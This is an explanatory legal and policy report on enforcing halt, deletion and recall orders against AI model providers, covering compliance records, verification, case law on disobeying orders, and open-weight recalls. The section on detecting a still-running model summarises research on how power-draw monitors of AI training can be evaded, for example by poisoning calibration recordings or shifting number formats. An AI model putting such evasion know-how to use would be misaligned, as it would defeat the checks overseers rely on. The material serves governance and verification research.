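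An inspector can sometimes prove that a device no longer holds a file by filling its memory with new data, which leaves no room for the old contents, and checking that the device can return that data. The method works only if the inspector knows how much memory the device has. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compared several versions and found that the one with both full erasure and a formal security proof needed the most computation, so it may suit only small devices. The method also can't rule out copies on other machines.

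As with food recalls, a law that makes it a crime to refuse a deletion order should specify what the provider must do, such as erase every copy on an agreed list, search for other copies and swear to the result.

### The records a halt order would need

A halt order is easier to document, provided that the company creates the records as it carries out the order. The main ones are:

- a receipt showing when the order arrived and who received it
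- the identity of the model version, including a fingerprint of its weights
- a list of every place that holds a copy, including partners' servers
- access logs, which show who opened or copied the weights, and serving logs, which show when the model answered requests
- the time of shutdown at each location
- the name of the person who certifies compliance, and what that person checked

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Two identical files have the same hash, but changing a single weight produces a different one. The hash therefore identifies only one exact version, so the order needs separate wording to cover altered copies.

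A provider could also give the regulator the fingerprint of the wrong model. Registering fingerprints before any dispute would make this harder. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that records fingerprints of a model's internal states during training. An auditor can later pick a small part of the computation and repeat it inside a protected area of a processor to see whether the results match.

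Logs have a similar weakness, because the company that keeps them can edit them. Chinese law already requires network operators to keep logs, but that does not show that the logs are accurate. If the provider sent the regulator a hash of its logs every hour during a halt, the regulator could detect any later change to those logs. The provider could still make false entries when first writing the logs.

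### A 24-hour order, step by step

Suppose a regulator serves an order at 9 am on Tuesday 2 March 2027 that gives a provider 24 hours to stop a named model from answering any requests. The provider runs the model in two of its own data centres, and a cloud partner runs another copy.

| Time | What happens | Record | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 am | The regulator serves the order | Signed receipt and the order itself | The provider knew what it had to do and by when |
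| 10 am | Engineers identify the model and locate three copies | Fingerprint and list of copies | The order covered this model, and the provider knew where to act |
| 2 pm | The provider shuts down its own two copies | Serving logs and the regulator's failed test requests | The provider obeyed for those copies and was able to act in time |
| Wednesday, 9 am | The deadline passes while the partner's copy is still running | The partner's serving logs | The provider did not fully carry out the order in time |
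| 11 am | The partner shuts down its copy | The partner's shutdown record | The breach lasted two hours |
| 3 pm | A senior officer certifies what happened | Sworn certificate | Who answers for the account if it is false |

The statute creates the duty to obey, so the provider's technical logs do not need to prove it. The logs also do not show whether the two-hour breach was willful. The delay looks like the partner's failure if the provider called on Tuesday morning and kept following up, but it looks like a refusal if a manager told the partner to wait until an important customer had finished a job. The messages between them would be the best evidence, so the order should require the provider to preserve its communications about the shutdown as well as its logs.

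### Destroying a model that is also evidence

Deleting a model on order can destroy the evidence that investigators need to establish what it did. Where refusing the order is a crime, the provider can also face prosecution for obeying it, because destroying records to obstruct a US federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison.

The FTC's Everalbum order let the company keep anything that a government agency had requested or that it had a legal duty to preserve, including evidence for a pending lawsuit. The company had to tell the FTC in detail what it was keeping and why. Once that duty ended, it had 30 days to confirm under oath that it had deleted the material.

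Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found only seven with binding requirements to stop a system or service. None fully specified what to preserve afterwards or when the system could run again. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services partly address preservation by requiring a provider that limits or stops a service over a major security threat to store the relevant records.

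For a dangerous model, a regulator could order the halt first and delay deletion until any appeal has ended. In the meantime, the provider could encrypt one copy, erase the rest, and split the key between itself and an independent custodian, so that neither could run the model alone. A matching fingerprint would show that the copy had not changed. This would keep the evidence available to both sides, but the custodian would need security as good as the provider's.

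### Detecting a model that is still running

Researchers are developing ways to monitor AI computers without relying on the operator's logs. Most of this work is meant for international agreements to limit AI development, but it could also help enforce an order to stop training.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a chip used for AI. The detector learned only the patterns of permitted work, which in this test meant answering requests or sitting idle, and flagged anything that didn't match. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

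The method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training to the recordings used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. The detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so an inspector would have had no warning that it had failed. Inspectors could test the detector by secretly running known training, but Kimpson found that a detector could pass an easy test of this kind and still miss better-hidden training. The experiment used a very small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. The results are promising but far from proof that the method would work in a large data centre.

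*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested a detector that had learned from examples of AI training. Kimpson reports that one disguise cut its detection rate to between 48 and 88 percent, although an additional test raised the rate to at least 98 percent. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for signs of training in a whole site's power use, but its evidence comes from simulated data.

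Measuring how much hidden computing took place is harder still. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the energy a calculation uses varies with things the operator controls, such as the number format. An operator can do its declared work with less energy and use the energy it saves for hidden work. On Nvidia A100 chips, an inspector with only power readings could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to 5.9 percent under the strictest conditions, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work.

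These power tests distinguish training from other work but do not identify which model is answering requests, so they would be little help if a regulator halted one model and let the provider keep serving others on the same chips. Network records might be more useful. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the operator can later show which declared work produced it. The proposal does not cover how to judge whether that work was allowed.

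*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that an inspector who knows the relevant technical settings can reproduce a model's answers exactly. To check compliance with a rollback order, the regulator could rerun a sample of recorded requests on a preserved copy of the older version and see whether the answers matched those customers received.

None of these methods would find a copy on computers the regulator does not know about. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that running a model for a few people takes relatively few chips. Scher therefore relies heavily on people, and suggests paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the US financial regulator does. Another suggestion is to require five or more employees from different divisions to certify compliance, which Scher considers cheap but ineffective against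 a highly competent adversary. It would still be better than one executive's signature, because a company that wanted to lie would need several people to risk prison.

### Do compulsory records make companies incriminate themselves?

In the United States, a corporate provider cannot refuse to prove that it deleted a model on the ground that it would be collecting evidence for its own prosecution. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, but the Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that this protection does not cover corporations.

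Under the required-records doctrine, the government can compel some individuals to produce records even if the contents incriminate them. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use sales records that a fruit wholesaler had to keep under wartime price controls. *Grosso v. United States* (1968) limited the doctrine to records that serve a regulatory purpose, are of a kind the business customarily keeps, and have some public character. Serving logs would probably qualify if the law required every large provider to keep them, but a form used only to find out whether a suspect had disobeyed an order probably would not.

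Managers have more protection than their employers because they can refuse to give incriminating testimony. But under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee who holds a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him, though prosecutors cannot tell the jury that he was the one who produced them.

A sworn certificate is closer to testimony than to an existing log. Suppose the law required the head of operations to certify compliance, and she had personally decided to ignore the order. She could not sign truthfully without confessing, so she would have a strong argument for refusing under the privilege against self-incrimination. Congress could avoid the problem by placing the duty on the company and letting it choose another signatory. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to written questions in *United States v. Kordel* (1970), holding that a company must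 appoint someone who can answer without incriminating themselves. The privilege does not protect a manager who signs a false certificate.

European companies have slightly more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission can demand documents and factual answers from a company but cannot make it admit an infringement. If the same rule applied to AI, the Commission could make a provider hand over its serving logs and say when it shut a model down, but could not make it say whether it had deliberately defied a recall. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the court gave individuals a broader right to silence when their answers could expose them to criminal penalties or similarly severe fines. Neither right would usually stop a regulator from proving a refusal, because serving logs and managers' existing messages are better evidence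 than a written confession.

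## Can a company be punished for disobeying an unlawful order?

In the United States, a court can sometimes punish a provider for refusing a halt order even if the order was unlawful, especially if the provider had a fair chance to challenge the order and did not take it. Under some statutes, however, the provider can bring a collateral challenge and escape the penalty by showing that the order was invalid.

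The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution stops the federal government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, which usually includes a hearing. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. For example, the Supreme Court held in 1908 that Chicago officials could destroy food they considered rotten before hearing from its owner. But if penalties start on the day of an order and no court will examine it for a year, a company that is fairly sure the order is unlawful may still obey because the penalties for being wrong would be too high, and then no court ever rules on the order.

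### Penalties too dangerous to test

In 1907 Minnesota lowered the maximum prices railways could charge. Anyone who sold a passenger ticket above the legal fare faced a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both, and every ticket counted as a separate offence. Shareholders of the Northern Pacific railway sued, and a federal judge barred Edward Young, the state's attorney general, from enforcing new limits on freight rates. Young went to a state court the next day to enforce them, and the federal judge held him in contempt.

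In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Minnesota's penalties for violating its railroad rates were unconstitutional even if the rates were fair. The penalties were so severe that neither a railroad company nor its staff would dare to challenge the rates, which had the same effect as a law forbidding them to go to court. The Court stressed that whether a rate was lawful depended on complicated technical facts that nobody had examined at a hearing. A halt or recall order based on a disputed judgment about a model's hacking ability would raise the same concern.

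The ruling does not give companies a general right to disobey an order and challenge it later. Congress can avoid the problem by providing another way to challenge orders. During the Second World War, a federal Price Administrator set maximum prices, and anyone who objected had 60 days to send him a protest. If he rejected it, they could go to a special Emergency Court of Appeals. That court could not suspend a price rule while it considered the case, and criminal trial courts could not consider whether the rule was valid. Albert Yakus and other beef wholesalers knowingly broke a rule within eight days of its issue. At trial they offered to prove that no wholesaler could obey it without losing money.

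The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the beef wholesalers' convictions in *Yakus v. United States* (1944) because they had never filed a protest. They could also have stopped selling beef while a protest was pending, whereas a railway had to keep serving the public. A provider under a halt order is more like the wholesalers, since it can obey by stopping sales.

The Court did not decide what should happen if a jury convicted someone who was still diligently pursuing a protest. Congress softened the rule later in 1944 by letting defendants ask for permission to take their objections to the emergency court. The Supreme Court went further in *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), a case about men charged with returning to the country after deportation. It held that if a crime depends on an earlier official order, and defects in the original proceedings denied the defendant any real court review,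 he must be able to challenge the order at his trial.

If Congress wants to rule out a collateral challenge, it also has to say so clearly. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a civil case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant can normally argue that an agency misread the law unless the statute expressly prevents it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, lets a company petition the appeals court in Washington but does not make this the only way to contest an order. A company facing penalties under the bill could therefore probably still argue that the order was unlawful.

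The FRONTIER Act is much closer to the wartime price law, because a developer could not dispute a final order when the Attorney General sued to enforce it. Its 45-day provisional orders are the part most vulnerable to legal challenge, because courts could review them only on constitutional grounds. If that limit also applied at trial, a jury could convict a manager even though no judge had considered whether the risk met the bill's definition. *Mendoza-Lopez* suggests that the courts would not accept such a conviction.

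### Disobeying a judge

A company has less room to disobey when the order comes from a court. In April 1963 a state judge in Alabama barred civil rights leaders from holding mass parades in Birmingham without a permit. Eight ministers, including Martin Luther King Jr., marched or helped organise marches anyway on Good Friday and Easter Sunday. Each received five days in jail and a $50 fine. They argued that the judge's order and the city's parade law violated their right to free speech.

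The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) that eight marchers should have asked the Alabama courts to lift a judge's order against their march before disobeying it. The majority left room for an exception if an order is "transparently invalid", or if people challenge it first and the courts delay or frustrate their claim. The encyclopedia entry *Walker v. Birmingham* records that the vote was 5–4 and that the Court later struck down the city's parade law, on which the order relied. That later decision reversed the conviction of Fred Shuttlesworth, one of the eight, for breaking the parade law on the same Good Friday march, but his conviction for disobeying the order stood.

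This matters for Anthropic's draft bill, which would require a judge to approve a halt. The provider would get an independent decision before it had to stop, but if it thought the halt was a mistake, it would have to appeal and ask for a stay rather than ignore the judge and argue the point at a contempt hearing. That is a reasonable exchange if the judge has heard both sides. In Birmingham, the judge acted on the city's request without hearing from the ministers.

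### Penalties that wait for a court

Large penalties are easier to defend if nobody has to pay them until a court has considered the order. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994) concerned a Wyoming mine with about 500 non-union workers. They had chosen two union employees from outside the mine to represent them on safety. The company refused to post the representatives' names and sued before the regulator could penalise it. It said it had to choose between giving the union an unfair advantage and risking fines of up to $5,000 a day.

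The Court sent the company back to the procedure in the mining statute. An independent commission and then an appeals court would review any penalty before the company had to pay it, so the company could get a ruling without first paying a ruinous sum. The threatened penalties were also smaller than they looked, since another mine that had resisted a similar demand paid $300 in total. Justice Scalia would have gone further, because he thought it was enough that the company could comply and then sue.

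A company that can challenge an order before a tribunal may still fail to get it suspended. In *Thunder Basin Coal Company v. Secretary of Labor* (1994), the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission denied the mine temporary relief because it had not shown a "substantial likelihood" of winning. Federal appeals courts use a broader test for a stay, weighing the company's chances of winning along with the harm to each side and the public interest. A provider that thought an order 60 percent likely to be unlawful might still fail to get a stay if the government had credible evidence of an attack.

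The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that would hear cases under Lieu's bill, has accepted much larger penalties. In *General Electric Company v. Jackson* (2010), it rejected General Electric's challenge to the law that lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order companies to clean up hazardous waste. A company that receives such an order cannot immediately ask a court to review it. It can do the work and then claim its money back, or refuse and wait for the EPA to sue. Refusing can cost $37,500 a day for up to six years, or about $82 million, plus up to three times the cost of the clean-up if the agency does the work itself.

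General Electric, which had received at least 68 of these orders, argued that no company could realistically refuse one. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. A judge can impose a fine only after finding that the order was proper and that the company refused it willfully and "without sufficient cause". The "sufficient cause" test works much like a good-faith defence. Even after making these findings, the judge can decide not to impose a fine.

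The company also argued that an order damaged its share price, brand and ability to borrow as soon as the agency issued it. The court held that the Constitution does not protect a company from the market's reaction, so a provider could not demand an earlier hearing just because an order had disrupted its stock market listing. But a halt order also stops a company from using its own property to serve customers, which is a much better basis for a due-process claim.

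The clean-up system is a poor model for an AI emergency. If a company refuses to remove waste, the EPA can hire someone else and bill the company. Homeland Security officials have no comparable way to switch off a model inside a private data centre, so the danger would continue while the company waited for them to sue. In addition, the fines in General Electric's case were civil, and the court did not consider whether a company could fairly test an order if its managers risked ten years in prison.

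### The right to sue immediately

Michael and Chantell Sackett filled about half an acre of their two-thirds-acre lot in Idaho with dirt and rock so they could build a house. The EPA said the land included protected wetlands, ordered them to restore it, and refused them a hearing. By the government's account, each day of disobedience could cost them up to $75,000, and only the agency could decide when to take them to court.

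In *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the Sacketts could sue at once under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. The government warned that the EPA would use such orders less if people could contest them. The Court replied that the orders would still bring quick compliance when there was no substantial reason to doubt their validity. Justice Ginsburg noted that the ruling let the Sacketts challenge the agency's authority over their land but left open whether they could also challenge the details of the order.

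A company can rely on *Sackett* only where Congress has not barred judicial review, because the decision interpreted statutes and did not announce a constitutional right. The clean-up law in General Electric's case expressly blocks early review. The export statute behind the June 2026 letter to Anthropic also excludes review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic could still have sued on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its powers, as its customer Legion did.

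Its executives could probably have made the same argument at a criminal trial. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), which involved an earlier export law with a similar exclusion, a federal appeals court accepted that judges could still consider whether the Commerce Secretary had exceeded the authority Congress gave him. Because the letter's legal basis was so doubtful, the executives would have had a serious defence, but they could have found out whether it worked only after prosecutors had charged them.

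### England and the rest of Europe

To decide whether an accused person can challenge an order, English courts look first at the statute that created the offence. The judgment in *R v Wicks* (1997), published by vLex, starts from the presumption that he can challenge the order he allegedly broke on any ground. Wicks had disobeyed a planning enforcement notice and, according to the Estates Gazette law report, wanted to argue that the council had issued it for an unauthorised purpose. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him because planning law made it a crime to disobey a notice that looked valid and that no court had set aside. He should therefore have challenged the notice before his trial.

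A year later the same court, the House of Lords, took a more generous view in *Boddington v. British Transport Police* (1998). Magistrates had fined Boddington £10 for smoking on a train, against a railway byelaw. The court held that he could argue in his defence that the byelaw was invalid, although he then lost that argument. *Collateral challenge defended or no smoke without fine* (1998) welcomed the decision as a strong affirmation of a defendant's rights. The practical difference from *Wicks* is that the byelaw applied to every passenger and Boddington had no obvious occasion to challenge it before he lit a cigarette, whereas the council had sent Wicks a notice that he could appeal.

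A halt order resembles the notice more than the byelaw, because it goes to one company that can respond immediately. If a British AI statute gave providers a proper right of appeal, they therefore probably could not argue at trial that the order was invalid, even if Parliament did not expressly rule out that defence. It is less clear whether an employer can be punished for ignoring a workplace prohibition notice that it later persuades a tribunal to cancel. Prosecutors could argue that the notice was in force when the employer disobeyed it, and the employer could answer that the notice should never have existed. It is safer for the employer to stop work and ask the tribunal to suspend the notice.

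Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a regulator may impose a punitive fine only if a court can later review both the facts and the law and change the result. The European Court of Human Rights applied this rule in *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), which concerned a €6 million competition fine. The EU's courts already have full power to change the amount of an AI Act fine.

This full review of the fine does not necessarily extend to the recall order behind it. EU law presumes that a Commission measure is lawful until a court annuls it, and a company normally has two months to seek annulment. In *TWD* (1994), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could not challenge a Commission decision in a national court if it clearly could have sought annulment but missed the deadline. A provider that ignored a recall and let the two months pass would probably face the same objection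 when it appealed against its fine.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider's lawyers think a halt order is 60 percent likely to be unlawful. Obeying costs the provider $10 million a day in lost profit, which it cannot recover even if it wins in court. Disobeying brings a penalty of $20 million a day, the maximum in Lieu's bill. A court will rule after 30 days, and the provider will follow the ruling.

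If invalidity is a defence, the provider pays the penalty only in the 40 percent of cases where the order turns out to be lawful, so the expected cost is $8 million a day. If there is also a good-faith defence, and an even chance that a judge would accept it when the order was lawful, the expected cost falls to $4 million a day.

| What the provider does | Expected cost per day | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
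| Obeys and challenges the order | $10 million | $300 million |
| Disobeys, and invalidity is no defence | $20 million | $600 million |
| Disobeys, and invalidity is a defence | $8 million | $240 million |
| Disobeys, and can also plead good faith | $4 million | $120 million |

A provider that cared only about its own costs would obey the order if invalidity was no defence. If invalidity was the only defence, the provider would refuse once its lawyers put the chance that the order was invalid above 50 percent. Companies often hire lawyers who agree with them, so many would get an estimate that high.

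The table leaves out the people the order is meant to protect. The lawyers estimate a 40 percent chance that the order is lawful, and if it is, refusal would leave a possibly dangerous model running for a month. The defences that are fairest to the company are therefore also the most likely to defeat an emergency order.

Faster review would reduce this conflict. With invalidity as a defence, refusing saves $2 million for each day before the ruling, or $60 million over 30 days but only $10 million over five. Compensation would also help. If the government had to repay profits lost to an unlawful order, obeying would have an expected cost of $4 million a day, the same as refusing with both defences, and the model would be off until the ruling. The clean-up law already repays some companies that carry out an improper order. But officials might hesitate to halt a dangerous model if a mistake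 could cost taxpayers $300 million.

Few managers facing prison would accept a 40 percent chance of conviction to save their employer $60 million. A good-faith defence might also protect them less than it protects the company. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a sincere misunderstanding of tax law could defeat a charge of willfully breaking it, but a belief that the law was unconstitutional could not. A manager who understood a halt order and disobeyed it because he thought it was void might still have acted willfully.

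Lieu's bill has no good-faith defence either. Good faith is a factor in setting the penalty, but there it means an effort to comply, not a principled refusal.

### Vague grounds and impossible demands

Critics object that nobody can know in advance what "catastrophic risk" means. US courts strike down criminal laws that are too unclear for ordinary people to know what they prohibit, or that invite arbitrary enforcement. A refusal offence mostly avoids the first problem, because the company learns from the order what it must do. The Birmingham ministers made a similar complaint about the injunction against them. The Supreme Court accepted that the injunction's vague wording raised serious questions, but said it plainly banned mass parades without a permit and that the ministers had understood this.

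Making an order clear does not limit when officials may issue one, and courts have tolerated very loose limits. In *Yakus*, the U.S. Supreme Court let the Price Administrator set any price that he judged "generally fair and equitable", within some further guidelines. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are much more precise. Lieu's definition of loss of control is less precise than those thresholds because it doesn't define "high-stakes context". A court would probably uphold both bills against a general challenge for vagueness, but it could still overturn a particular order that lacked evidence.

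Impossibility is a stronger objection. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court confirmed that someone accused of civil contempt can defend himself by showing that he is currently unable to obey. He must produce evidence of this, and he cannot reargue whether the original order was correct. In a criminal case, a willfulness requirement gives similar protection, because a manager who fails to do something impossible does not do so willfully. An AI statute should state this defence explicitly, as China's judicial interpretation partly does.

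The defence should be narrow, because an order can be difficult or expensive to obey without being impossible. In June, for example, Anthropic could still obey by switching its models off for everyone. A very short deadline can also be reasonable. The mining regulator gave Thunder Basin fifteen minutes to post a notice, and the commission saw no likely problem with that because the task was so simple. Fifteen minutes to find every copy of a model on three continents would be clearly unreasonable. A provider should also lose the defence if it made obeying impossible itself, for example by removing its off switch after officials had warned it.

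### Politics and free speech

The Birmingham case shows how badly the rule against disobedience can work when officials are hostile. A week before the injunction, a woman asked the city commissioner, Eugene "Bull" Connor, for a permit to demonstrate. He refused and said, "I will picket you over to the City Jail." The U.S. Supreme Court held that his refusal did not excuse the ministers, because they had neither applied again after the injunction nor asked a judge to change it. By the time the Court struck down the parade law, King had gone to jail for disobeying the injunction.

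An AI company might face the same problem if a president used a halt order to punish it for its politics. The company could allege an improper motive, but the best evidence would be in officials' private messages, which a court reviewing the order within days would be unlikely to see. Written reasons would not expose every bad motive, but they would help because a judge could compare them with the technical evidence and with how officials treated rival models. The prior approval in Anthropic's draft bill would help more, and a statute could limit that requirement to halts longer than a few days.

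Providers can also argue that a halt restricts speech. American courts have held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, as in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which concerned encryption software. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed to programmers.

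Weights fit this second description better than most software does, because they are billions of numbers that a training process produces, and hardly anyone reads them to learn what their author thinks. An order that stops a model from breaking into computers would therefore have a good chance of surviving a free-speech claim. It would not have that chance if it stopped the model from criticising the government, because it would then target ideas, which users have their own right to receive.

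The hardest case is a ban on publishing weights before anyone has downloaded them. If a court treated publication as speech, the ban could be a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before the speech takes place. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, requires the censor to go to court promptly and justify such a ban. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order points out that export law already exempts some widely distributed software, and links that exemption to First Amendment values.

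### Who takes the blame?

A company can obey or disobey an order only through its staff. In *Ex parte Young*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that the railway would have to find an employee willing to risk prison before it could test the law. The freight statute applied to every officer, agent and employee, with up to 90 days in jail for each violation, so a clerk could have been jailed over the directors' pricing decision.

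Threatening junior staff with prison could make an AI halt order more effective, since a frightened engineer may switch the model off even if the chief executive objects. But it would be unfair to an engineer who lacks the authority to switch it off, or whose managers say that the company's lawyers have obtained a stay of the order. A better offence would cover the company, the officer named in the order, and anyone who knowingly blocks the shutdown or orders others to keep the model running. It should protect an employee who reasonably relied on a manager's statement that the order was no longer in force.

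### Which safeguards are compulsory?

The Constitution leaves Congress a good deal of choice about how companies contest an order. The table gives the position in the United States.

| Safeguard | Legally required or a policy choice? |
|---|---|
| A realistic way to get a court ruling without first risking ruinous penalties | Required, under *Ex parte Young* |
| A prompt hearing after an emergency order | Required in some form; a two-day deadline is a policy choice |
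| Some court review of the order before a criminal conviction can stand | Very probably required, under *Mendoza-Lopez* |
| Freedom to raise invalidity at trial | A policy choice if the company had another fair way to challenge the order, under *Yakus* |
| A good-faith defence | A policy choice if penalties wait for full review, as in *Thunder Basin*; otherwise it may be what saves the law |
| An order clear enough to follow | Required for criminal punishment |
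| A defence for genuine inability to obey | Required for civil contempt; a new offence should state it expressly |
| An automatic stay during an appeal | A policy choice, and a dangerous one in an emergency |
| Compensation for an unlawful halt | Mostly a policy choice |
| Protection for junior staff who lack authority | Mostly a policy choice |

The best design would make the provider stop first, give it a hearing within two days, and let it ask a court for a stay immediately. Civil penalties could build up from the deadline but become payable only after a court had upheld the order. Prosecutors could charge managers who kept a model running during those first days, but no one would go to prison until a court had upheld the order. Providers would then have little reason to disobey in the hope that a court would overturn the order, and officials would have to defend every challenged order.

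## Recalling a model whose weights are already public

Microsoft has twice tried to withdraw a model after publishing its weights, and complete copies of both models stayed available. No regulator had ordered either withdrawal. A refusal offence is meant to make unwilling publishers take the same step, but these cases show that copies can stay available even when the publisher cooperates.

### Two models Microsoft took down

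Researchers at Microsoft's Asian laboratory published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on 15 April 2024. Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours, according to Android Authority. The team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or harmful text. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) reports that Microsoft policy required a Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication.

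Other people copied WizardLM 2 in the few hours before Microsoft withdrew it. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports only that "several people" downloaded it, and Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain* says users then uploaded it through various channels. One of them, alpindale (2024), put the larger version back on Hugging Face, one of the two sites Microsoft had just removed it from. OctoAI, a cloud company, had started running the model for customers shortly before the withdrawal. It kept the service open and ran its own toxicity test.

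VibeVoice, which turns text into realistic speech, was public for longer. Microsoft (2025) released it on 25 August 2025 and removed the text-to-speech code on 5 September, after finding that people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". In an earlier version of the notice, Microsoft said it had disabled the project until it was confident that "out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No publisher could guarantee that for weights that other people already held.

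Microsoft also took down the weights of the largest VibeVoice model, but somebody had uploaded a copy on 4 September, according to *vibevoice-models*, a later collection of copies. The collection describes an audible disclaimer and a hidden watermark as built into the weights, so copies should still carry them. Such safeguards are worth having because they do not depend on anyone obeying a later order.

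A smaller VibeVoice model stayed online, and Microsoft's *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face lists about 35,000 downloads for it. The page lists 649,000 for a newer real-time model, which Microsoft released in December 2025 with restrictions on custom voices to reduce the risk of deepfakes. The models have different uses, so the difference in downloads does not prove that people preferred the safer one. But a good replacement can draw ordinary users away from a withdrawn model, and this is the closest an open-weight publisher can come to a rollback. Someone who wanted to imitate a particular person's voice would have little reason to switch.

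Neither case shows what would happen if a regulator ordered the hubs (websites that store and distribute models) to remove every copy they could find. Microsoft had a weak legal basis for demanding the removal of VibeVoice copies, because it had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and share it. A regulator with its own statutory power would not have that problem. Hubs sometimes remove models on their own initiative. Hugging Face took down an altered model marketed for cyberattacks in October 2026, but *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that many others without safeguards remained.

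### Blocking an app but leaving the weights

Several countries acted against DeepSeek's app in 2025 without restricting the weights of its models. Besides the Italian order, South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded the company to suspend new downloads in February. Downloads resumed in April. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Throughout this time, anyone could download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, and American cloud companies offered the model on their own servers.

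Leaving the weights alone made sense because the regulators were mainly worried about DeepSeek's app sending personal data to China, and a copy of R1 running on a user's own computer sends DeepSeek nothing. If the danger had been in the model itself, blocking the app would have done little about it.

### Why the copies keep working

Each download is a complete working model that its publisher cannot monitor or switch off remotely. Even an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in defence of open weights concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace.

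Fingerprints help a hub find exact copies of a model, but people routinely change a model's files for ordinary reasons. One contributor converted the largest VibeVoice model to work with a standard software library. Others compress models to save space. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large Chinese model, take up about 5.6 terabytes at their usual precision and 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). The compressed version works nearly the same way, but its files have different fingerprints.

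A hub would therefore have to look for relatives of the recalled model as well as exact copies, and it would have many models to search. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories (project pages) on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), published six months earlier, studied about two million.

Researchers trace families of models using a Hugging Face tag that records which model a new one came from. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts a derivative only if it has this tag, has more than five downloads and comes from a model on the study's list. It also leaves out re-uploads prepared for people to run on their own computers. This method is sensible for measuring how developers build on each other's work, but a recall would also have to cover the re-uploads, so the study's count of derivatives is a minimum for a regulator's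 purposes.

Some copies have also been modified more than once. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 percent of downloads went to models that developers had modified in at least two successive rounds. An order that covered only direct modifications of the original would miss these models. The figure is for all of Hugging Face, and the share could be much higher or lower for any one model.

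A regulator could use download counts to judge whether a model is popular, but not to work out how many copies exist or what percentage of them a recall had recovered. A company's automated systems may download the same model hundreds of times, while one download can supply every computer in a university.

### Who an order can still reach

An order could close the publisher's download pages and hosted service. It could also stop updates, but an update may fix the danger, so the order should forbid new versions that keep the dangerous ability and allow repairs and warnings.

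A regulator could turn next to model hubs and cloud companies. Removing a model from Hugging Face would make it harder for new users to get, but would not affect anyone who already has it. Cloud companies matter more for very large models. Modal, for example, sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and runs it on servers it controls, so it could stop serving the model as quickly as Anthropic stopped serving Fable 5.

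Businesses that build products on open-weight models can also be identified, at least in principle. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses Chinese models only through approved US-based service providers. An order to those providers would stop Airbnb's use without anyone contacting Airbnb. Thomson Reuters runs a heavily retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen on its own infrastructure, so a regulator would have to contact the company and say whether the order covered retrained versions.

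The regulator would first have to know that these companies used the model. According to AsiaOne, the Trump administration is considering making US companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. The aim is to discourage them from using Chinese AI, but the same information would give a regulator something like the list of buyers that a food company uses in a recall. A private register covering models from every country would work better for recalls, without shaming anyone.

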